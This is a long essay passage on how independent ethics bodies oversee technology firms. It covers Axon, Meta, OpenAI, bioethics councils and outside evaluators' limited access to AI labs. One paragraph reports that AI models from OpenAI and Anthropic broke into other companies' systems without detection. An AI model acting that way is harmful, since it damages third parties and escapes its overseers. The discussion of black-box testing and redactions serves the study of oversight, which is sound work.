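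On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to develop Taser drones for installation in schools and other public places, alongside live-streaming cameras. Less than ten days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Barry Friedman, its former chair, told The Markup in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board first, "as our operating principles required". Nine members resigned on 6 June. The Markup's count of twelve board members matches the vote total, though some other accounts say thirteen.

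Axon had a rule about which decisions must come to its ethics board, but the rule failed because only Axon could enforce it. The members' only sanction was to resign, and their resignations led Axon to pause the drone programme. But by April 2023 the company was again describing robots with "less-lethal" weapons as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker.

The members' ability to publish mattered more in the end than any power to veto. In January 2023 the members who had resigned from Axon's ethics board released their own report on Taser drones, which recommended, among other things, that no drone should ever use force without a human decision. Their statement is on the website of the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that had worked with the board. When The Markup looked for the board's earlier reports on Axon's site, they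 appeared to be gone. A board that publishes only on the company's website can lose its public record when its members leave.

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and The Markup found no public reports or operating principles on its website.

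The board's advice on face recognition lasted longest. In 2019 it had said that the technology should not go on body cameras until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races and genders. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith called the trial early field research rather than a product launch. Axon could argue that the technology had improved, but the board that would have judged whether it met those conditions no longer existed. Friedman told the Associated Press that the company was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

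The board kept face recognition off Axon's cameras for roughly six and a half years, including three and a half after most of its members had left. That is a substantial achievement for a body with no binding power, but Axon was willing to postpone that product. The chief executive personally believed in the drones, and in a 2019 book he had imagined one stopping a shooting at a daycare centre. On the drones, Axon did not even consult the board.

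### OpenAI's expert council: asked how, but not whether

OpenAI announced an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The company chose the eight members, who are researchers and clinicians working on subjects such as children's development, depression and people's relationships with technology. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It committed to sharing the results of the work, but the announcement does not mention any right for the council to publish independently.

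Within hours of the announcement, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. In January 2026 the company briefed the council on this "adult mode". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, the members unanimously opposed it. They thought users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors would find ways to access adult mode. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council it planned to go ahead.

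Evidence supported the worry about minors. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times misclassified minors as adults in about 12% of cases, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI put off the launch in early March and shelved the feature indefinitely later that month. In September 2026 it still had no date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The outcome was roughly what OpenAI's advisers wanted, but they may have had little to do with it. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the decisive objection may have come from investors, who saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to OpenAI's reputation. Engineers had also struggled to train a model that would write erotica without producing illegal scenarios. heise online's *OpenAI also buries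 plans for ChatGPT adult mode* gives the reported reasons as criticism from investors and resistance inside the company. Because investors and engineers objected as well, the cancellation is very little evidence of how much influence the advisers have.

The council seems to have had more influence over how OpenAI builds features than over whether it should build them. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted several future members about parental controls, and their comments shaped the tone of the messages that parents receive if a teenager seems to be in distress. In February 2026, a month after the unanimous warning, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) named the council as a partner on a feature that lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if they need support. This work is useful, but it involves no public verdict on whether OpenAI ought to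 do something. The council is known to have reached only one such verdict, which became public through a newspaper.

### Meta's Oversight Board: binding, on one post at a time

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, set up a much stronger body. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta paid $130m into an irrevocable trust to fund the board and added $150m in 2022, so it cannot simply take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member votes. Users can appeal directly to the board, which chooses which appeals to hear and publishes its reasoning. Its decision on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law.

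Meta still had a large say at the start. It chose the board's four co-chairs, chose the other first members with them, and appointed the trustees. The trust protects the board only against a sudden cut in funding. The board's members know that when the money runs low, Meta must decide whether to pay in more.

The main limit on the board is that its binding power is narrow. In 2023 it considered a video, which Meta had left up, in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta followed the board's order to take the video down but declined its recommendation to suspend his Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. The ruling was binding only for that video, so Meta was free to refuse the suspension, which would have offended a government.

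Meta sometimes follows its Oversight Board's recommendations. In February 2024 the board agreed that an altered video of President Biden could stay up because it broke no rule. But the board called Meta's rule on altered media incoherent, because it covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-made video, audio and images.

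The board cannot make Meta consult it on a change of policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without asking the board first. In April, when the new rules had been in force for three months, the board complained that Meta had made the changes hastily and had published nothing about any prior study of their effect on human rights. Meta, like Axon, decided which large decisions to bring to its board, even though Meta's board had protected funding, protected members and binding rulings.

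### OpenAI's directors: a legal power that did not hold

The directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI had the strongest power on paper. They could dismiss the chief executive, not just advise him, and the organisation's rules put its mission of benefiting humanity ahead of returns to investors. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

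Sam Altman returned as OpenAI's chief executive five days after the board fired him in November 2023. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but they negotiated because the company would have had almost no staff if the employees had left. Fortune (2024) describes the three directors who lost their seats as focused on the safety of highly capable AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later left OpenAI, told the magazine that the episode "sort of sealed the deal" for him.

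The dismissal has weaknesses as a case of moral judgement under pressure. The directors published a sentence of explanation and no evidence. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in an interview the following May that Altman had misled the board, as Fortune (2024) reported in a separate article. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The employees who revolted had not seen a reasoned case for the dismissal, so it is hard to blame them for not accepting it. A fuller explanation on the first day might have won some of them over, although the share sale would still have given them a reason to want Altman back.

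The strength of a body's formal power over an AI company depends partly on whether the people who would lose by its use could leave and take what makes the company valuable with them. OpenAI's employees could do this. The same legal power would probably be firmer at a hospital or a bank, where staff cannot all move to one rival in a week.

Some directors of OpenAI's non-profit sit on a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined both the board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Few new directors criticize their own company so openly. He also asked outsiders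 to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The clearest such result from the committee would be holding back a model that management, investors and most of the staff wanted to release.

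## Bioethics councils and how they were captured

Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and biology. They have advised governments and companies for about fifty years, long enough to see what happens to moral advisers over time. American presidents have replaced council members or dismissed whole councils, and drug companies have paid the ethicists who assess them. According to one influential account, the advisers also stopped asking questions their clients had no use for.

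### Capture by the appointing government

In a speech in August 2001, President George W. Bush announced limits on federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists obtain by destroying embryos a few days old. He also announced a President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Leon Kass of the University of Chicago, a long-standing critic of human cloning. The council had 18 members, whom the president could dismiss at any time, and it did not have to reach a consensus.

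Critics complained from the start that Bush had stacked the council with conservatives. Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian who served on it throughout, disputes this in The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public*. He mentions that the journalist Ronald Bailey predicted from the members' writings that they would split 10 to 8 against cloning embryos for research and 9 to 9 on stem cells. In July 2002, 10 of the 17 remaining members recommended a four-year moratorium on cloning for research. The council was too evenly divided to simply approve whatever Bush wanted, but if an outsider could roughly forecast its vote from the list of members, so could the person who chose them.

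The wording of the question mattered too. Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist on the council, recalls in *A 'Full Range' of Bioethical Views Just Got Narrower* (2004) that 10 of the 17 members first voted against recommending a ban. The question was then changed late in the process, and 10 favoured a moratorium, which she says the council had never discussed in its meetings. At least three members must have voted with both majorities. They may not have changed their minds, since a person can oppose a ban and still accept a pause, but the final wording determined which majority's view reached the president.

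On 27 February 2004 the White House told Blackburn that her time on the council was over. William May, a theologian and medical ethicist, left with her. Both had opposed the ban and the moratorium. A week later, in *Reason as Our Guide* (2004), Blackburn and Janet Rowley, another scientist on the council, complained about two of its reports. One report quoted a researcher as saying that the real goal of research on ageing was to keep people alive forever. They had asked, without success, for quotations from more representative researchers as well. In an interview quoted in Reason's *Bioethics Blast from the Past*, Blackburn later said that someone had asked her whom she voted for when the White House was vetting her for the council.

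In The Washington Post's *We Don't Play Politics with Science* (2004), Kass called the charge of stacking the council "malicious and false" and wrote that Blackburn's opinions had nothing to do with her replacement. He said the council was turning from reproduction and genetics to neuroscience, and that her work had kept her from many meetings. Slate found that she had missed about half. Rowley, who shared her views, kept her seat, and May said he had never planned to stay longer than two years. The White House explained that the two members' terms had expired in January, but when a reporter asked, a spokeswoman confirmed that every member's term had expired, according to an article quoted in Corpus Callosum's *Strange Way To Run An Ethics Board* (2004).

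Outsiders cannot settle the motive, but the new appointments moved the council's membership towards the president's position. Slate's columnist, who thought Kass was lying, suggested setting the motive aside by imagining that lightning had killed Blackburn. Bush would still have filled three seats, one of them vacant since 2002. He chose Diana Schaub, who had described cloning for research as "slavery plus abortion"; Benjamin Carson, who had signed a petition against all human cloning; and Peter Lawler, a fierce opponent of abortion who said he did not oppose cloning for research. None was a biomedical scientist. It is harder to show that the council's verdicts also moved, because its main vote on cloning came before the change.

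In *Reflections on Public Bioethics* (2005), Kass defended the council by arguing that earlier commissions had consisted mainly of academic experts who shared the scientists' outlook and, after some hand-wringing, approved whatever scientists proposed. His was a council "on bioethics, not a Council of bioethicists", and its members were supposed to reflect disagreements in the country at large. Cook, of the newsletter BioEdge, told Blackburn and Rowley that research programmes rest on moral assumptions which scientists have to defend like anybody else. Both points are fair. But if a council claims to mirror the public's disagreements, the balance of views among its members matters a great deal, and here one politician with a declared position chose that balance.

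President Obama used the same power more bluntly. All 18 members received letters dated 10 June 2009 ending their service the next day, less than four months before the council was due to expire. Their final meeting was about two weeks away, and they had planned to approve a report on organ transplants and a paper on health care reform there. Some observers suspected retaliation, because several members had signed a statement disagreeing with Obama's stem cell policy. Edmund Pellegrino, the council's last chair, and F. Daniel Davis wrote in *President's Council on Bioethics* (2009) that they did not know the reason and that the president had simply exercised his prerogative. A White House press officer said Obama would appoint a new commission to offer "practical policy options". Robert George, one of the dismissed members, told Catholic News Agency (2009) that Obama really wanted a "more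 uniformly liberal" one.

Obama's commission ended with his presidency, and according to a 2022 white paper on the National Academies website, the United States had not had a federal bioethics commission since 2017. The government can also dismiss advisers in fields well beyond bioethics. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had dismissed hundreds of experts who volunteered to advise the government on research.

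### Capture by the industry judged

While Bush was choosing his council, Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001) that bioethicists who warned doctors against gifts from drug companies were accepting money from the same companies. Pfizer, Monsanto and others supported the bioethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Another centre had announced a Research Integrity Project funded with $587,870 from a drug company's foundation.

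Some companies had set up ethics boards two decades before the technology companies did. Geron, a Californian biotechnology company, paid for some of the university research that first isolated human embryonic stem cells. It formed an Ethics Advisory Board in 1998 because its managers expected a public argument and wanted an outside evaluation, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*. Advanced Cell Technology, a smaller company planning similar work, asked the Dartmouth ethicist Ronald Green to help form its board. The federal government did not oversee this research. Elias (2001), in *Absent federal oversight, stem cell companies police themselves*, reported that the boards helped the companies set policies on recruiting egg and sperm donors and disposing of embryos, and that the companies pointed to their advisers as proof of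 good conduct.

The advisers had a reasonable case. Green argues in *Under advisement* that such work keeps academics at the cutting edge of their fields and helps ensure that companies apply new science ethically. With no regulator, a donor was probably better off with a board's rules than without them. Evan DeRenzo, who charged a drug company by the hour for her advice, told Elliott that objectivity was a myth and that everyone has some stake in how their work turns out. Thomas Donaldson of the Wharton School compared ethics consultants to auditors, whom companies also pay but who stay honest because they need a good reputation.

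Elliott replied to Donaldson that ethicists are harder to check than accountants. If an accountant ignores false books, another accountant can examine them and prove it. Ethicists disagree for respectable reasons and may change their minds, so nobody can tell whether a consultant was persuaded by argument or by money, or was hired for integrity or for agreeing with the company. Concern for reputation therefore restrains ethicists much less than auditors. Elliott thought ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". This objection is strongest when a company cites its board publicly, and weaker when the board only gives advice in private.

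Most of Elliott's evidence concerns conflicts of interest rather than shifts in anyone's judgement, and one of his cases is evidence against capture. The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, published a set of essays on Prozac in its journal, some of them critical. Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, then withdrew its annual gift of $25,000, the Center's largest from any company. The editors had published without regard to Lilly's reaction, against the Center's financial interest. Elliott reports that some colleagues found this reassuring, while others thought funders would eventually get their way if editors had to make that choice often enough.

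More troubling, the profession's own task force on bioethicists who consult for profit endorsed their taking payment from drug companies. Eight of its ten authors had taken industry money, according to The American Prospect's *Pill Pushovers* (2003). They may well have believed what they wrote, but they were approving a source of their own income.

#### A fake study and three review boards

The best test of paid moral review comes from institutional review boards, the panels that must approve most American experiments on people. These boards used to belong mainly to universities and hospitals. Companies may also pay a commercial board, and Elliott worried that a company could take a rejected study to a more lenient one. He admitted he had no evidence that commercial boards did worse than the others. When he served on a hospital's own review board, it approved, over his objections, trials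 that gave placebos to severely ill psychiatric patients. The hospital earned money from those trials.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as a medical device company in 2008 and early 2009. They invented a gel for surgeons to pour into a woman's abdomen after an operation, along with past animal tests and a researcher with a forged medical licence, and sent the plan to three commercial ethics review boards. Two boards asked for so much more information that the investigators gave up. One of these called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third asked for simpler wording in the consent form and then approved the study by 7 votes to 0, recording that the gel was "probably very safe".

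The third board was Coast IRB. The chairman of the subcommittee that held hearings on the test said in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012) that Coast's chair had not read the full plan. Coast usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a study, and it had sent researchers a coupon for a free review. One of its doctors asked whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the gel, as the application claimed, which he could have checked in the FDA's public database. He added that the answer would not change his recommendation.

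The investigators also set up their own review board, with a three-legged dog as its president, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study involving surgery, and a research coordinator explained that the price was low and the turnaround quick.

One approval out of three can't show how often boards fail, because the sample was tiny and the investigators had picked boards with light paperwork. The two boards that refused were also commercial, so payment by the client does not force a reviewer to approve. But a company needs only one approval, and if it can choose its reviewer, the most careless board on the market sets the standard. The same would be true if AI companies could choose among competing ethics reviewers. Coast closed within weeks of the hearing, so the damage to its reputation did have consequences, but only after federal investigators had spent more than a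 year on an undercover operation.

Commercial boards' share of reviews of experimental drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The report also found that the two responsible agencies had never assessed how well the boards protect people. Officials call these boards "independent" because they do not belong to the institution doing the research, but they still depend on its fees. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026) warns that private equity ownership can add another conflict of interest.

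### Capture by the client's way of thinking

The sociologist John H. Evans described a much less visible process in *Playing God?* (2002), a history of the American debate on human genetic engineering. Advisers who can give the client advice in the form it wants gradually replace those who can't, without anyone having to take money or lose a seat.

According to Evans, theologians and scientists in the 1960s openly debated ends, asking whether human beings should try to redesign their own species and what human life is for. Scientists feared that the debate would lead Congress to regulate them, and they preferred oversight by advisory commissions. The commissions answered to officials, who had to justify decisions to citizens of many faiths and none. The officials therefore needed a short list of ends that nearly everyone accepted and a method for applying it. The standard list became respect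 for people's choices, doing good, avoiding harm, and fairness. The commissions then asked only whether a technique served those ends. Theologians who questioned the ends themselves had nothing to contribute to the reports, and a new profession of bioethicists took over.

Evans used citations in publications on human genetic engineering from 1959 to 1995 to identify the most influential writers in each period. Theologians were prominent early on but later lost ground to bioethicists. He also followed arguments through government. In 1980 three leaders of national Protestant, Jewish and Catholic bodies wrote to President Carter to warn about genetic engineering. A presidential commission took up the warning. In its 1982 report, it treated the fear of "playing God" largely as a worry about consequences and responsible use, which officials could act on.

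The main objection is that the narrowing was right. People in a diverse country will not agree on what human life is for, so a public body that answers the question imposes one group's religion or philosophy on everyone else. On this view, the short list of shared principles is a fair compromise, not capture. Evans replies that pluralism did not make the change inevitable, since people of many faiths had already been debating ends in public, and that the change protected research from elected politicians. Theologians also helped to bring the change about, which is another difficulty for the claim of capture. A former Jesuit and a professor of Christian ethics both sat on the federal commission that made the list of principles official. Citation counts can show who lost influence, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone pushed them out.

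Later events support Evans's claim about what officials want. Kass, whose council tried to bring ends back into the discussion, found it very hard to educate policymakers "unless you are prepared to tell them what they ought to do". He conceded that the council had no demonstrable effect on specific policies. The Obama White House then closed it for preferring discussion to consensus. Neither episode shows that scientists planned the narrowing of the discussion, the more contentious half of Evans's thesis.

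The sign of this kind of capture is a change in the questions a body asks, which can happen even while its answers stay consistent and honest. OpenAI's expert council has advised far more on how to build features than on whether to build them, which would worry Evans.

### Three bodies that held up better

In 1972 a journalist revealed that the US Public Health Service had watched syphilis progress untreated in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, for forty years. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Bioethics Today notes that this first national commission was created by an act of Congress, whereas many later ones were created by presidential order. The health secretary appointed its 11 members, no more than five of whom could have done research on human subjects. To keep the commission's advice from being ignored, Congress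 required the secretary to publish each recommendation within 60 days and invite comments. The secretary then had 180 days to accept it or publish reasons for refusing.

The commission worked until 1978 and wrote the Belmont Report, whose principles still underlie American research rules. The department had a duty to answer the commission, but this did not ensure action. It proposed rules to protect people in mental institutions from abusive research, as the commission had urged, and then never adopted them. The duty also did not protect the commission's successor, a board that had to approve any federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The government let that board lapse in 1980 and did not replace it, which blocked the funding for more than a decade without any official having to defend a ban.

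Much of Evans's account is also about the commission. A secretary can accept or reject a proposed rule within 180 days, but can do little with a reflection on the purpose of medicine. The deadline protected the commission from being ignored, and it may have encouraged the commission to think like a regulator.

In 1982 the British government appointed a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider IVF and research on embryos. Its 16 members reported in 1984 and disbanded. They proposed a licensing authority and a legal limit of 14 days on growing embryos for research. Three members rejected all research on embryos, and the committee printed their dissent with the report. In 1985 MPs backed a bill to ban such research by 238 votes to 66, but it ran out of time. Parliament adopted the committee's scheme in 1990. The law bars doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the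 licensing authority.

Warnock's committee was temporary, so its members had no reappointment to lose and the government had little to threaten them with. They were more exposed to the scientists' outlook. The 14-day limit allowed the work that embryologists wanted to do and ruled out nothing they could do at the time, because nobody could then keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long. Laboratories came close only in 2016, and in 2021 the main international society of stem cell researchers dropped its blanket ban on going further. The limit has therefore faced its hardest test more than thirty years after the committee disbanded.

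The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, created the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in 1991, when Britain had no national bioethics committee. Since 1994 the foundation has shared the cost with the Medical Research Council, which is publicly funded, and Wellcome, a much larger charity. The council chooses its own topics, and no minister can close it. Three American national commissions have opened and closed since it began.

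Having three funders protects the Nuffield Council on Bioethics less than one might expect, because two of them, the Medical Research Council and Wellcome, pay for biomedical research. Wellcome's fortune also came from a drug company. A verdict that scientists ought to abandon a promising field would displease both. The council's best-known judgements haven't tested this. In 2018, for instance, it concluded that editing the genes of future children could be acceptable in some circumstances. The council is well placed to judge a government or a single company, but less clearly so to judge medical research as a whole.

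### What AI could copy

A legislature could copy most of the National Commission's design for AI. It could create the panel by statute, cap the number of members who have worked for AI companies, and make a named minister answer every recommendation by a deadline. The panel could easily print dissents, which would make it harder for a chair to present a close vote as a consensus. Members of a panel appointed for one question, like Warnock's, don't have to worry about being renewed, but the panel can't revisit the question when circumstances change. A permanent body should be funded from outside the field it judges, which is only partly true of Nuffield. Warnock's experience also suggests agreeing limits before anyone can cross them, because the people they will bind have less reason to resist at that stage. A later body then has to defend those limits once they start to restrict what people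 want to do.

Medicine had other advantages. American research rules took hold because the government was paying for much of the research and could withhold the money, while AI companies largely pay for their own. British embryo research took place in a few laboratories that an authority could license and inspect, under a limit counted in days. Officials can measure the computing power used to train an AI model, but better methods keep changing what a given amount of it can do. Parliament also had time, since the first IVF baby was born in 1978, twelve years before the law.

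Perhaps the biggest difference is who held the knowledge. Warnock's committee included an embryologist, Anne McLaren, who could use published research to explain what happens in an embryo around the fourteenth day, without needing any company's permission.

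## What the judge knows, and who lets it see

A panel judging a new AI model has far less published science to go on than Warnock's committee had. The company that built the model knows what data it was trained on, how it did in internal tests and what went wrong during development, but publishes only part of this. The usual complaint that an ethics board "doesn't understand AI" tends to hide the other ways a panel can be ignorant.

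### Three kinds of ignorance

A judge may not know how the systems work, how to reason carefully about ethics, or how the affected people live.

Technical ignorance can make a judge too harsh or too lenient. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outside testers with little access may miss a model's dangerous abilities or overrate them. A moral judge who relies on those tests will repeat their errors. Suppose a synod approves a chatbot for church schools after watching it refuse twenty dangerous requests. If the refusals came from a filter that the schools' version lacks, the synod hasn't seen how that version would respond.

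People who know the technology well may still reason badly about ethics, often by treating a choice of values as a measurement. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if testers found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Testers might correctly find that a model falls below that threshold, but somebody still had to decide that 49 deaths would not be enough and that unfair treatment of a million job applicants would not count at all. There may be good reasons to reserve government intervention for extreme cases, but they are moral reasons, and testers can apply the threshold without giving them.

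A judge who does not know how affected people live will overlook problems that are obvious to those people. A panel might approve a telephone assistant for benefit claims because its answers are accurate, without asking how a deaf claimant would use it. Kalkar and colleagues cite a framework by their co-author Gabriella Waters that puts disabled people on testing teams and tries systems out in homes and workplaces. This gap in knowledge is also geographical. According to a mapping study cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), people from the Global South are consistently under-represented, both among those who evaluate AI's social effects and among the people the evaluations consider.

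A body can reduce much of its moral and social ignorance without anyone's permission, by hiring a philosopher or talking to claimants or warehouse workers. Records of how a system performs in use are harder to get, because the organisation using it holds them, if anyone has kept them. When Michigan's state auditors examined an unemployment agency's algorithm, the agency depended on its software supplier for the data and failed to provide it completely or on time.

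Judges usually turn to an AI lab because they lack technical knowledge. Published papers and the public version of a model supply some of it, but a judge who wants to know what the lab found before release, or what it left out, has to ask the lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders' access to the most advanced systems is at the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending the model questions and reading its answers.

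### Which questions need access

Many moral questions about AI can be answered without access to a company's internal data. A judge can check whether a question is one of these by assuming the company's best technical claim is true and seeing whether the verdict changes. For example, if an arms maker says that its autonomous weapon never mistakes a civilian for a soldier, someone who objects that no human would answer for the killing can accept the claim and still object, while the verdict of someone who objects only that such weapons make mistakes depends on the maker's data.

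| Question | What the judge needs to know | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| May a machine decide to kill a person? | Ethics and law of war, and roughly how targeting systems fail | Mostly public |
| Who should bear the cost of jobs lost to AI? | Employment figures, and what happens to people who lose work | Public bodies, unions, workers |
| Should a city use a model to screen housing applicants? | Errors among its own applicants, and how staff treat the results | The city and its supplier |
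| Should a company offer AI companions to teenagers? | Effects on users, and how many get past age checks | Families and clinicians, partly the company |
| Does a model have interests of its own? | How the company trained it to talk about itself, and its inner workings | Mostly the lab |
| Has a lab kept its safety promises? | Incident records and internal decisions | Almost entirely the lab |

Outsiders can judge the wording of companies' promises without the companies' help. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades what companies have published about managing severe risks. It gave Anthropic's framework 90% for its commitments to share test results with suitable audiences. The framework got 50% on outside replication of its tests, because the company had promised to release material but not to have anyone repeat the work.

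An outside judge who relies on a company's records may not learn whether it did what it promised. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and learned that its models had done something similar to three other firms some months earlier, because a contractor had put a test environment online by mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that nobody detected those break-ins when they happened. An outside judge who praised Anthropic's caution that spring would have been relying on records that Anthropic had not checked.

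A company can also exploit the idea that outsiders need access. If an executive tells a bishop that seeing the systems would change the bishop's view of autonomous weapons, the executive should be able to say which fact would change it.

### How access turns into dependence

Where a judge does need access, dependence on the lab tends to grow in stages.

At first, a company grants access voluntarily and may withdraw it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested earlier ones. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company, Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Access later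 resumed, and in December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. If a government institute can lose access for a while, a university ethics centre has little reason to count on keeping its own.

Charnock and colleagues also reviewed public reports up to January 2026 and found that outside testers usually had black-box access, meaning they could question a model and read its answers but could not examine its internal workings. They distinguish this from grey-box access, which shows some internal signals, and white-box access, which opens the whole model and lets the tester retrain it. The testers often received information they could not verify, and they had days to work instead of weeks. The British institute and Apollo Research, a testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

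In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The evaluators would see far more than before, so the argument moved to what they could publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that they should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised editorial independence. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies then sought significant control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets.

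The terms differ by company and by evaluator. According to the companies' replies, summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reviews and approves reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose that it has made large cuts. Reuters also saw a contract under which evaluators may publish confidential details without the company's consent, so better terms are possible.

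#### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

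METR would therefore do well on a check of its funding, but Anthropic limited the evidence it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

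Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up rival developers. That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who thinks AI is already moving too fast. But a person familiar with the labs told Reuters that the secrets overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Elster distinguishes weighing an expert's arguments from deferring to the expert, and readers can only defer when redactions hide the evidence.

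METR was making a technical assessment. A moral body deciding whether Anthropic ought to slow down would probably get worse terms, since companies more easily see why they need testers than critics. The DeepMind Health panel had unusually good terms and still argued with the company over information about research and products.

#### Who stays, and what they come to think

A company can end up with friendly evaluators without expelling a critic if it keeps inviting back the people it finds easy to work with. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led other researchers to call for legal protection. Anthropic gives publishing freedom to evaluators it already knows, while a new firm has to get through a probationary period first. This has a similar effect, whatever its purpose.

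The labs and evaluators have also discussed a rule that would bar evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time. The rule would protect secrets, but it would also make those evaluators as dependent as an institute with a single funder, because they would have nowhere else to take their skills if the company shut them out.

METR has now told the public how much Anthropic removed, so we have better evidence of what might happen to METR than of what has happened to others. If Anthropic keeps working with METR, that will count in Anthropic's favour.

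Regular contact can also produce a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues quote researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and lab staff. Evaluators and lab staff share networks and similar ideas about which AI risks matter, and the researchers feared a "monoculture". Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe.

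Evaluators who share a lab's fear of catastrophe may still judge it very severely on weapons and loss of control. They are more likely to err by ignoring a question that neither they nor the lab's staff consider important, such as how the technology affects call-centre workers. The same risk applies to the clergy whom Anthropic has briefed on its premises.

Contracts can slow this process. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators settle their access rights before a review begins, so that the company cannot cut them off when they find something worrying. Their access would match that of the company's own senior staff doing similar work. Kalkar and colleagues would also let an evaluator conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company could not benefit from withholding it. Moral bodies could adopt this rule at once by publishing what they asked to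 see and what they received, and by declining to approve what they could not examine.

Some American states are starting to address access in law. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits by outside auditors who are financially independent of them. California will certify evaluators but does not require any company to use one. The Illinois audits cover only catastrophic risk, and neither law gives a church or an academy any right of access.

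### FrontierMath: a sponsor nobody could name

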